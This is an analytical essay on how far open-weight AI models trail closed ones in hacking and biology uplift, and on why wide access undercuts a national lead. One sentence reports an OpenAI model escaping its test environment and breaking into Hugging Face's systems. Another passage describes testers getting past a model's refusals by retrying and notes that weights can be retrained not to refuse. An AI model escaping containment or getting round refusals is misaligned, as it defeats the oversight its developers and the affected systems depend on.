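Most measurements put the best open-weight models three to seven months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on an index of general ability that keeps the same scale over time. It measures each major open-weight model's lag as the time from the public release of the first closed model with an equal or higher score to the day the open model's weights came out. On 3 December 2026, the strongest open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor, Fable 5.2, led with 368. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

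Other methods give similar answers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but its figure is close to Epoch's. The U.S. Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, found a longer lag. Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged the model about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was then six months old.

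General scores show no steady trend in how far open models lag behind closed ones, though headlines often say the gap is closing. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. In Raschka's data, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when its weights came out, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95 and Ergo was 175. The argument from dispersal does not depend on the lag shrinking. If it stays at four months, the capabilities companies sell access to today will be available for download in four months.

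The real gap is probably somewhat larger than these figures suggest. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. Developers can also tune a model to score well on well-known public tests. Zhipu placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but CAISI scored it 12 points below Opus 4.8 on a widely used public test of software repair. On CAISI's own private test, the gap was 19 points, and CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than even the older Opus 4.6.

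A model's general score is also a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Moonshot says it deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026), so the model's overall rank may overstate how useful it would be to an attacker.

### The lag in hacking ability

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has made the most detailed public measurement of how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier in hacking. Its July 2026 paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. UK AISI chose them because each was a candidate for the strongest open-weight hacking model when it came out.

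The testers gave the models 70 short tasks, each requiring a particular skill, such as finding flaws in software, working out how a compiled program functions, or defeating encryption. Eighteen of the tasks suited a person with a technical background but little security experience. Another 25 required one to three years of security experience, 19 required three to ten years, and eight required more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task and could process up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At all four difficulty levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest hacking models released four months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

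UK AISI also tested models on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack through four sections of a company network with about 20 machines. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and has to plan and carry out everything else alone. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 stalled at around step 11, getting as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and below the frontier in hacking.

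UK AISI estimated from these results that the lag was four to seven months. Its earlier estimate, based on internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, was six to ten months.

The open-weight models were also cheaper to use, in one case by a factor of about 45:

| Test | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Full-length network attempt | Opus 4.6: $85 | GLM-5.2: $46 |
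| Full-length network attempt | Opus 4.5: $85 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $1.19 |
| Short task that both models always solved | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| Short task that both models always solved | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $0.28 |

These costs are estimated from the developers' advertised prices, and UK AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so actual costs may differ. The network comparison also overstates V4-Pro's cost advantage, because V4-Pro got less far for $1.19 than Opus 4.5 did for $85.

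V4-Pro occasionally refused a short task, mostly in reverse engineering, but the testers got past this by retrying a few times. Anyone who has the weights can also train the model not to refuse.

UK AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so it has probably underestimated them slightly. It treats the network results as weaker evidence than the short-task results because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks, and because a model that stalls may lack either hacking skill or the ability to stay on course through a long job. The simulation also has no defenders watching the network and no penalty for setting off alarms. The results cover only hacking, not biology or any other field.

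In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had ever observed. GLM-5.2 matched models from before those jumps, and UK AISI cautions that its result can't be used to predict whether open-weight models will make similar ones.

There is stronger evidence that a lag of several months exists than that it has narrowed. The earlier estimate comes from internal tests that outsiders cannot examine, the later one is based on two models, and the two ranges overlap between six and seven months. Even the upper end of these ranges gives defenders little time. UK AISI describes the lag as a preparation window, in which defenders can use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers get similar models without safeguards.

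### Why Kimi K3 looked much further behind

Later that July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was better at hacking than GLM-5.2, but that both were far below the best American models.

The assessment relied heavily on ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University test that uses 41 known flaws in the software that runs web-page code inside Google's Chrome browser. A model receives a version of the software with one of the flaws and has to turn it into the most powerful attack it can. The most severe attacks let the attacker run any code on the victim's machine. The Decoder reports the American average on ExploitBench. The testers also ran Kimi K3 through The Last Ones.

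| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws turned into full control of the target, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the 32-step network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. The two strongest closed models in earlier tests had managed it six and seven times out of ten.

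It may seem odd that UK AISI could find open-weight models only four to seven months behind and then, within weeks, find the best of them so much weaker. But the lag is a length of time, while the table shows distances in ability. They are related as follows:

distance in ability = lag × average rate of progress at the frontier during the lag

A model six months behind the best closed models is nearly as good if they have improved slowly, but one only weeks behind can be much worse if they have just leapt forward. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, scored 157 on Epoch's index of hacking ability, and Mythos Preview, released in April, scored 165. An open-weight model that scored 157 at the end of April would have been less than two months behind but 8 points short. In October the best open-weight model was six to seven months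 behind but only 11 points short.

CAISI rated GLM-5.2's overall hacking ability as similar to that of Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. In the same set of tests, GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench, compared with 38% for Opus 4.8, 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Mythos Preview. On a set of high-school mathematics problems, however, GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview both scored about 99%. Nearly all strong models now solve those problems, so the problems are no longer useful for telling them apart.

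The choice of task matters too. ExploitBench measures only the ability to turn known flaws into attacks, and the leading closed models have a large lead in that skill. UK AISI's short tasks cover several skills, including defeating encryption and attacking websites. Only eight of the 70 tasks were at expert level, although the institute found the same matches between open and closed models when it repeated the comparison with its full set of 96 tasks and a much larger token limit.

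Irregular, a security firm that tests AI models, saw a similar pattern. In *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, it reports that Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to solve any of its multi-stage attack scenarios. Among publicly evaluated models, closed ones first solved these scenarios in early 2026, so open-weight models were roughly half a year behind on this task. But Kimi K3 solved nothing in Irregular's hardest set, which involves finding new flaws in real software. Irregular thinks the model has enough security knowledge and mainly lacks the reliability to keep a long operation going through setbacks.

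CAISI and UK AISI had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability. The public gets those models with the safeguards on, so those tests don't measure how much help an ordinary criminal would get from them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI, which found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, while Opus 4.7 refused so many of the hacking tasks that SaferAI could not finish testing it. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI concluded that the most capable models are not the ones that pose the most risk.

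The number of months by which open-weight models lag behind the frontier can understate how useful they are to attackers, because a criminal may get more from a mediocre model that complies than from an excellent one that refuses. This does not apply to a government with its own frontier developers, because it can arrange to use a model without the safeguards.

### Whether open models have reached the April level

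By October 2026, open-weight models had nearly matched the hacking ability that closed models had shown in April. On Epoch's index, Zhipu's newer model GLM-5.3 scored 160, just below GPT-5.5 at 162 and Mythos Preview at 165. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had by then reached 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of these scores come from only a few tests, so differences of two or three points may not mean much.

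Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, goes further, saying that GLM-5.3 crosses the Mythos threshold "by all measures". Epoch's index does not support this, since it places GLM-5.3 five points lower. But Lambert is right that the model is close enough for a fair test of the warnings people gave in April.

Epoch's researchers then tested GLM-5.3 on real software. Companies often publish a security fix some time before it reaches users, and attackers can study the fix to find the flaw. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that, in an offline experiment, GLM-5.3 used such fixes to build working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser without human help. Each attack cost about $1,000. The researchers could not repeat the result with Chrome, though they think a stronger model or better instructions might succeed.

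The failure on Chrome is consistent with Kimi K3's results on ExploitBench, where all the flaws come from Chrome's engine. The two studies suggest that open-weight models can now break into some widely used programs but still struggle with some of the hardest to attack. Firefox has more than 200 million active users, so even this limited ability is a considerable change from July.

### Whether an unskilled person could use them

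The largest open-weight models do not fit on a home computer. Irregular says Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 2.8 terabytes of memory even at one byte each. Users must own or rent a server cluster to run it.

Renting is cheap, though. UK AISI's most expensive full-length attempt with an open-weight model cost $46, and Epoch's Firefox attacks cost about as much as a used laptop. Epoch also found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched frontier performance within a year. If that still holds, home computers should be able to run models with the hacking ability of early 2026's frontier models by early 2027. However, Epoch's finding concerned general performance, and small models may do worse at long attacks.

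Reliability is a greater obstacle than price. When each attempt costs little, an attacker can keep retrying with a model that succeeds once in ten attempts, but only where failure has no consequences. Kimi K3 could fail nine times in The Last Ones without anyone noticing, but on a defended network, one of those failures might alert the staff, who would then lock the attacker out.

The tests also leave out much of the work of an attack. The Last Ones starts after someone has already got into the network. Epoch's researchers set up the Firefox experiment and knew what to ask for. Lambert points out that even a working browser attack is only one stage, since the attacker still has to lure victims to a prepared website. None of these experiments tested how far an untrained person would get with the model, so the results are good evidence about what a moderately skilled attacker could do but only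 indirect evidence about beginners.

### Biology

In biology, unlike hacking, researchers have tested beginners directly. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices carried out biology tasks in a real laboratory, one group with help from AI models available in mid-2025 and the other without. Both groups had little relevant experience, averaging 4.3 and 4.6 on a 30-point scale. AI help made no significant difference to whether people completed the core set of tasks.

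That counts against the idea that a chatbot can turn a beginner into a competent laboratory worker. However, a trial of this size can miss a modest benefit, so finding "no significant difference" doesn't prove there was none. The age of the models matters more. Open-weight models lag closed ones by three to four months, so models about as good as those in the trial were available for download by late 2025. Kimi K3.1 Pro matches a closed model from September 2026, so people can now download a model more than a year ahead of those the participants used. The trial is therefore evidence about the open-weight models of a year ago, but it didn't test any as capable as the current ones.

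On written and computer-based tasks, by contrast, AI helps novices a great deal. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with AI had 4.16 times the odds of answering correctly compared with novices who had only the internet. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%. Novices with AI still got most answers wrong, but on many of the individual tests they came close to human experts or beat them.

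UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, contains a similar result. Non-experts who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9) of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who used only the internet. In the other study, however, novices with AI scored slightly lower than those without it on a set of long virology questions, the one exception to the general improvement.

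The contrast with the laboratory trial may arise because copying a correct protocol from a screen does not give a person the manual skill to carry it out or the judgement to see why a culture has died. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cautions against comparing effect sizes between written tests and laboratory trials. It concludes that lone actors mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, and are still held back by a lack of expertise and the difficulty of the physical work.

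According to the same review, other groups are likely to benefit differently. Organised groups can combine the information with skills and equipment they already have. Laboratory insiders can get around the checks that stop outsiders. States gain less relative to their already high starting point, but even a small improvement may matter more when a government has specialists and advanced facilities to apply it. A trial of 153 novices is therefore weak evidence about the actors most likely to succeed.

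Few studies have tested open-weight models on biology. The most direct is in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which examined whether releasing the model Beam would add to the risk from models already available. Beam's developers gave ten novices access to Beam and ten access to Kimi K3, and asked them to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. The novices did no laboratory work. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and the developers concluded that neither model gave novices material help.

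The study cannot support that conclusion. It had no group working without AI, so it could compare the two models but could not show how much either one helped. One of the ten participants using Kimi K3 scored 56 points, about 85% of the group's combined total. The developers treat this person as an outlier who makes the average unreliable, but the outlier may be the most important result for security, because one capable person is enough to cause harm. Twenty participants are too few to tell whether the model made the difference or whether that person would have done well anyway.

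CAISI tested how often models refused sensitive biology questions. GLM-5.2 answered them more often and in more detail than the American models did, but less often than other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the test does not measure how useful they were.

The developers of closed models are already taking precautions. *BioTIER* (2026), a paper on measuring refusals, notes that Anthropic applies special protections to Claude Opus 4.8 because the model could plausibly help people with basic technical backgrounds pursue known biological weapons. Anthropic judged that the model did not cross the higher threshold, which concerns experts and novel weapons. OpenAI likewise classes GPT-5.5 as "High" in biological and chemical capability. Kimi K3.1 Pro now scores about the same on Raschka's general index as a closed model newer than either of these. A general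 index cannot show whether Kimi is equally strong in biology, but if it is, people can download a model with no enforceable protections that gives the kind of help Anthropic and OpenAI thought it necessary to guard.

### Harm so far

Criminals and armed groups already use AI, but the best-documented cases mostly involve closed models. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) mentions a New York Times report that Boko Haram militants in Nigeria use mostly closed AI models to plan attacks and gain tactical advantages.

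*The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the consultancy Booz Allen, lists several attacks run largely by AI. In autumn 2025 Anthropic reported a large espionage campaign in which AI did almost all the work. In July 2026, during a test of OpenAI's models, one got out of its test environment and broke into the systems of the model library Hugging Face. This was a containment failure rather than a crime, and Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. In August, suspected Chinese state actors reportedly used autonomous AI against several government bodies in an Asian country.

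Published cases of misuse would lean towards closed models even if attackers used open-weight models just as often, so these cases do not show that attackers avoid open-weight models. Anthropic can publish accounts of misuse because it sees what its customers do, but nobody keeps records of what people do with downloaded weights on a private server. Investigators may find the damage without learning which model helped to cause it.

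An alternative is to look for a rise in total harm after a capable open-weight model comes out. Lambert did this with GLM-5.3 and saw little public evidence that much had changed more than a month after its weights appeared. He also argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos itself had leaked in April. He thought a leak would have sped up existing trends without causing a sudden change.

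A wave of disclosures then revealed critical flaws in widely used software, and some people called it "Black October". At the end of that month, Lambert largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it, and said that "fine" might be the wrong word for a costly and turbulent period. He also cited reports that the specialists who respond to cyberattacks were overstretched.

The October disclosures are ambiguous evidence. People often disclose flaws so that others can fix them, and AI helps defenders as well as attackers find flaws. Lambert himself sees the strain on responders as a sign that the system is working. He also mentions a suspected theft of billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, but thefts from such exchanges were common long before AI could hack. Nothing in these events shows that an open-weight model caused them. But a month or two is a short time to look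 for harm, since victims can take months to notice a break-in.

### What has dispersed and what has not

Some dangerous capabilities have therefore already spread to many states, firms and individuals, but others have not. If Epoch's lag of six to seven months holds and somebody publishes a strong enough model, open-weight models would match the hacking ability of October 2026's leading closed models by about April or May 2027. UK AISI's caveat about sudden jumps applies to this forecast too, since GLM-5.3 was still slightly short of Mythos Preview half a year after Mythos Preview appeared.

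| Capability | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Attacking small, weakly defended networks after getting in | Dispersed, but unreliable, and tested only without active defenders |
| Turning published fixes into attacks on some popular software | Dispersed to people with some skill and about $1,000 |
| Completing long attacks reliably and breaking the hardest software | Months away in open-weight models |
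| Written help with dangerous biology | Probably dispersed, with few direct tests of open-weight models |
| Enabling a novice to do the laboratory work for a biological weapon | Not shown for any model; the main trial used models from mid-2025 |
| Abilities found only in unreleased models | Confined to their developers and chosen partners |

Groups with some skill and a modest budget have gained the most so far, including organised criminals and the many governments without a frontier AI developer. They can use a downloaded model instead of hiring specialists. Lone beginners have gained less than the availability of model weights suggests, particularly in biology, where the hardest part is still the laboratory work.

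## Why wide access weakens a national lead

A country at the frontier has to worry about anyone who can download a dangerous model, as well as its main rival. Pulling further ahead of that rival does not directly reduce the threat from everyone else. This is the main argument for the claim that neither the United States nor China can win. Its weakest point is that it ignores what a leader could do while it is ahead.

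### What racing has to assume

The most detailed attack on the case for racing comes from a law professor at Peking University, Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. Abiri examines the belief that a country should put off regulating AI until it has won, and calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice". The belief makes sense only if all of the following hold:

1. *Durable lead.* A burst of unregulated speed opens a gap that rivals cannot quickly close.
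2. *Low drag.* Rules slow developers down so much that removing them brings a worthwhile gain in speed.
3. *Net security benefit.* Reaching the frontier first adds more security than hasty, lightly governed deployment takes away.

Abiri rejects all three assumptions. On whether regulation slows innovation, Abiri argues that well-designed rules can help but concedes that bad ones are costly. The Dodd-Frank Act, which the United States passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year. Wide access matters little to that dispute but bears directly on the other two assumptions.

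Abiri argues against a durable lead using figures from Stanford's AI Index. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. During 2024, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and from 24.3 points to 1.6 on the mathematics test MATH. The gaps narrowed even though the United States had about ten times China's AI computing power and attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion.

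These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. By the end of 2024 the best models were nearing full marks on MMLU and MATH, so the gap had to shrink regardless of who led. Chatbot Arena measures which answers people like, and that is a poor guide to whether a model can break into a network. Large gaps can still appear on newer, harder tests. On ExploitBench, for example, Kimi K3 scored less than half as much as the leading American models. Abiri's conclusion that advantages last months rather than decades fits the later evidence, but the claim that rivals soon reach "functional parity" does not fit the evidence on hacking. Abiri also wrongly writes that the weights of Llama 3 "leaked within days". The news report cited for this dates from March 2023 and concerns Meta's first LLaMA model.

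Abiri considers net security over three periods. In the near term, cheap models help forgers and hackers. In May 2023, a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly pushed down share prices. Within a few years, Abiri expects AI to help more people make biological weapons, and quotes a claim in a RAND report that language models lower the educational and knowledge barriers. In the long term, competitors rushing to build AGI would neglect the work of controlling it.

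This evidence shows that AI can hurt a country that leads in AI. It does not show that deregulation caused the harm, because Abiri never compares a country that regulated with one that did not. The biological evidence also predates the laboratory trial in which AI gave novices no significant help. There is also a tension in the argument, because if capabilities spread within months whatever Washington does, American rules alone will not stop people from downloading a Chinese model. Abiri answers that governments must coordinate their rules, so the argument depends on cooperation that may not happen.

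Abiri concedes that racing might be rational if a year of superiority let a country secure its critical infrastructure or achieve a breakthrough in defence.

### Why a lead over China does not protect against others

With the assumptions about racing set aside, the inference from dispersal runs as follows.

1. A country is in danger from anyone who has a dangerous capability and is willing to use it.
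2. A lead over China can reduce only the danger that comes from China.
3. The remaining danger depends on what everyone else can do, which stays the same when the leader pulls further ahead.
4. Threats of retaliation work poorly against many of these others.
5. The more of them there are, the likelier it is that at least one succeeds.
6. A country can therefore be far ahead of its rival and still be unsafe.

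If the United States doubled its lead over China tomorrow, a ransomware gang with a downloaded model could still do everything it can do today. Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* explains why by distinguishing two kinds of policy target. A *frontier target* concerns the best systems, which need enormous computing clusters, while a *fixed-capability target* concerns one particular ability, such as helping a novice attack the power grid. The cost of matching the frontier keeps rising, but the cost of any fixed ability falls once somebody has achieved it.

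Toner compares the spread of dangerous AI capabilities to a world in which building a nuclear bomb took less uranium every year. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The US and China are competing to have the most advanced AI, but the danger from terrorists depends on whether they can get AI that reaches a fixed level of capability.

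Between states, superior strength can substitute for defence. Abiri traces this idea to the political scientist A.F.K. Organski, who argued that a much weaker side would be foolish to start a fight. The argument holds only if the weaker side expects to be punished. China has cities, trade and a government that wants to survive, and it would expect the United States to work out who launched a major attack. A gang that runs a downloaded model on rented servers may expect never to be found. Someone who releases a pathogen may leave no trace, or may not mind dying. Even the strategy paper that Toner criticises relies on deterrence only between the great powers, and uses controls over chips and model weights, along with safeguards, to keep dangerous AI from terrorists.

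Deterrence still works on some of these groups. Criminals want victims who can pay, which gives them a reason not to cause a catastrophe, and Washington can pressure governments that shelter them. People who cannot be deterred are probably a small minority of those with access, but if access is wide, even a small minority could be many people.

### How the number of capable groups changes the risk

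Suppose that N groups are able to cause a catastrophe and that each has the same small chance, p, of doing so in a given year. If the groups act independently, the chance that none of them succeeds is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times. So:

chance of at least one catastrophe in a year = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Nobody has measured each group's yearly chance of success, but suppose for illustration that it is 0.1%. The total risk is then about 1% a year with ten groups and about 63% with 1,000. Stopping one of the 1,000 completely would lower the total only from 63.23% to 63.19%. To get back to 1% with 1,000 groups, defenders would have to make each group about a hundred times less likely to succeed.

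The groups' chances of success are unlikely to be independent, because they would use the same few models against the same software and defences. When a powerful new model comes out, the danger from all of them rises together. Suppose that one year in ten is a bad year, in which each group has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that the other nine carry no risk. The average chance per group is still 0.1% a year, but the chance that at least one of 1,000 groups succeeds in a given year falls from 63% to 10%. The expected number of catastrophes is still one a year, but there would be about ten in each bad year, when hospitals and emergency services would be least able to cope.

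The assumption that every group has the same chance of success is just as doubtful. If ten groups are skilled and the other 990 each have a one-in-a-million chance, the chance that at least one group succeeds is barely higher than it would be with the ten alone.

| Illustrative assumption | 10 groups | 100 groups | 1,000 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, 0.1% each | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| One bad year in ten, with 1% each | 1.0% | 6.3% | 10% |
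| Ten skilled groups at 0.1%, the rest at one in a million | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.1% |

N therefore has to count only groups that could carry out an attack, so the number of people who have downloaded a model is a poor estimate of it. In hacking, a moderately skilled team can already do a good deal with open-weight models, so wide access probably raises N considerably. In biology, the last row may be closer to the truth as long as most beginners fail at the laboratory work. Better models could change that without any more downloads if they made some of the 990 capable of an attack.

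### How long everyone stays exposed

The risk also depends on whether defences are ready when a capability becomes widely available. For any one capability:

months of exposure = months that defences take − months until wide access

If defences are ready before a dangerous capability becomes widely available, nobody is exposed. But if wide access follows the frontier by five months, roughly in line with the measured lags, and defences take nine months, everyone is exposed for four months, including the country that developed the capability.

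Now suppose the leader reaches the capability three months sooner. If open-weight developers still follow five months later and defenders still need nine months, the period of exposure starts three months earlier and lasts just as long. This assumes that both delays start when the leader reaches the capability, but either might not.

| Illustrative case | Frontier | Wide access | Defences ready | Exposure |
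|---|---|---|---|---|
| No acceleration | Month 3 | Month 8 | Month 12 | 4 months |
| Frontier three months sooner, same delays | Month 0 | Month 5 | Month 9 | 4 months |
| Same, but followers keep to their own timetable | Month 0 | Month 8 | Month 9 | 1 month |
| Same, but defenders keep to their own timetable | Month 0 | Month 5 | Month 12 | 7 months |

Followers speed up when the leader does, because they distil its new models, sometimes within a day, and learn from its research. This weakens the best argument for acceleration, which is that every month the leader gains gives defenders another month to prepare. That would be true if Chinese and other open-weight developers were going to reach the capability in month 8 anyway. Defenders, however, could realistically keep to their own timetable. A hospital that replaces its computers every few years won't replace them sooner because an AI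 laboratory made faster progress.

The table covers a single capability, but a race produces one after another. If a new dangerous capability appears once a year and each brings four months of exposure, the world is exposed for a third of the time. If one appears every four months, the exposure is continuous. Sustained acceleration can therefore increase total exposure even if each period stays the same length.

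### What defenders can do with a lead

Even if dangerous capabilities will eventually spread, a lead at the frontier is very valuable when defenders can finish preparing first. Toner calls the time available to prepare an *adaptation buffer*. For cyberattacks, Toner suggests helping infrastructure companies rework their security, building the best models into defensive software, and planning for recovery. For biology, the suggestions include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, and developing drugs that work against many viruses. Toner, who is not an expert in either field, offers these as a rough indication of how much work is needed.

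Companies can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide access, for instance by keeping frontier models private for a while, which Toner supports. Researchers can also lengthen it by forecasting a capability before it appears, so that defenders start sooner. In the example above, a forecast four months ahead would eliminate the exposure.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that controlling the spread of AI gets harder as more companies develop it, and that such controls also block beneficial uses. They want governments to reduce the harm that a given level of spread causes. *To defend against malicious AI* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) proposes a "digital immune system" of AI models that learn what normal activity looks like and contain anything suspicious, from phishing emails to malicious DNA designs.

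Project Glasswing is the largest attempt so far to use a lead in this way. Anthropic launched it on 7 April with partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public and let the partners use it to find flaws in their own software. By June, the project was expanding from about 50 partners to roughly 200 (Tolomia, 2026, *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*).

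The partners found many software flaws. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that Cloudflare, which carries much of the web's traffic, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reported that by October, Anthropic's count for April to July had reached at least 129,000 verified flaws. Anthropic based that number on a survey of some of the partners and thinks the true total is at least five times higher.

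Fixing the flaws went much more slowly. Anthropic had also scanned open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. By 22 May it had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had fixed 75. The industry normally allows 90 days for a fix, so it was still early, but some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies repairing their own code were faster. They used a publicly available Claude model to fix over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

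According to the security company VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Anthropic's public ledger for open-source software listed 37,966 findings on 2 November, with only 217 marked as fixed. It had gained nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes since early September.

Comparing 217 with 37,966 is unfair to the maintainers, however, because they can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), an earlier VulnCheck analysis, provides figures for a fairer comparison. In September the ledger showed 202 fixed flaws and 2,096 that Anthropic had reported but not confirmed as fixed, so about 9% of the reported flaws had confirmed fixes. Anthropic's separate dashboard counted 421 fixes, which would still be less than a fifth of the reported flaws. As Cornelißen (2026)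 points out in *Glasswing*, outsiders can measure only this open-source part. Flaws that Microsoft or Cisco quietly fix in their own products never appear in the ledger.

Maintainers also judged many of the flaws less serious than Anthropic's model, Claude, had. Of the flaws both rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers called only 51.3% high or critical. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Schneier complains that Anthropic asks people to trust its numbers without releasing the details. VulnCheck adds that attackers have exploited only two of 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and argues from this that the danger was exaggerated. But the number would also be low if defenders were finding flaws before attackers did.

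By October, about six months after the launch, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had nearly caught up with Mythos Preview in hacking. The buffer had therefore almost run out, while most of the reported open-source flaws were apparently still unfixed. Even after a flaw is fixed, attackers can use the fix to work out how to attack people who have not yet updated, as Epoch AI's Firefox experiment showed. Defenders have to find a flaw, fix it and get the fix installed, and so far AI has sped up the first step most.

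Anthropic has since widened access for vetted security teams. In one test of Claude Opus 5.5, safeguards blocked all 50 attack tasks for ordinary users. They blocked none for teams with permission to simulate attacks, and those teams completed 34. A developer can give defenders more access than everyone else only if the model is closed, and defenders lose this advantage once attackers can download a model that is as good.

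### Whether more capability favours attack or defence

If better AI helps defenders more than attackers, dispersal might eventually do little harm. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, studied this before AI could do much hacking. Their model concerns zero days, which are flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. A system has N flaws, of which attackers find A and defenders find D, each at random. The number of zero days that attackers can expect is then:

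A × (N − D) ÷ N

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders search for them equally hard. If each side finds 10, the attackers can expect nine zero days (flaws the defenders haven't found), because the two sides mostly find different flaws. If each finds 50, the attackers can expect 25. That number falls back to nine if each finds 90, and to zero if each finds all 100. Increasing both sides' capability therefore helps the attackers at first and the defenders later. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in ground invasions, where an army leaves gaps in its line until it is large enough to cover the whole front.

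In this model a flaw is harmless as soon as the defender finds it. Glasswing suggests otherwise. If defenders fix only a tenth of what they find, close to the share in the September ledger, the result changes completely:

| Flaws each side finds, out of 100 | Usable by attackers if defenders fix all they find | Usable by attackers if defenders fix a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.9 |
| 50 | 25 | 47.5 |
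| 90 | 9 | 81.9 |
| 100 | 0 | 90 |

With this change, better discovery on both sides helps attackers whenever defenders fix less than half of the flaws they find. How quickly defenders fix flaws can therefore matter more than who has the best model for finding them.

Two other assumptions affect the model's results in opposite directions. Garfinkel and Dafoe treat each side's discoveries as unrelated, but similar AI tools may find the same flaws, which would favour defenders. There is some sign of this in Anthropic's ledger, where duplicates rose from two to 1,670 in two months. VulnCheck attributes the rise to other people finding the flaws first. The model also assumes that no new flaws appear, but developers add code every day, and AI-written fixes can introduce flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defenders would win decisively if their tools could find most flaws faster than new ones appear.

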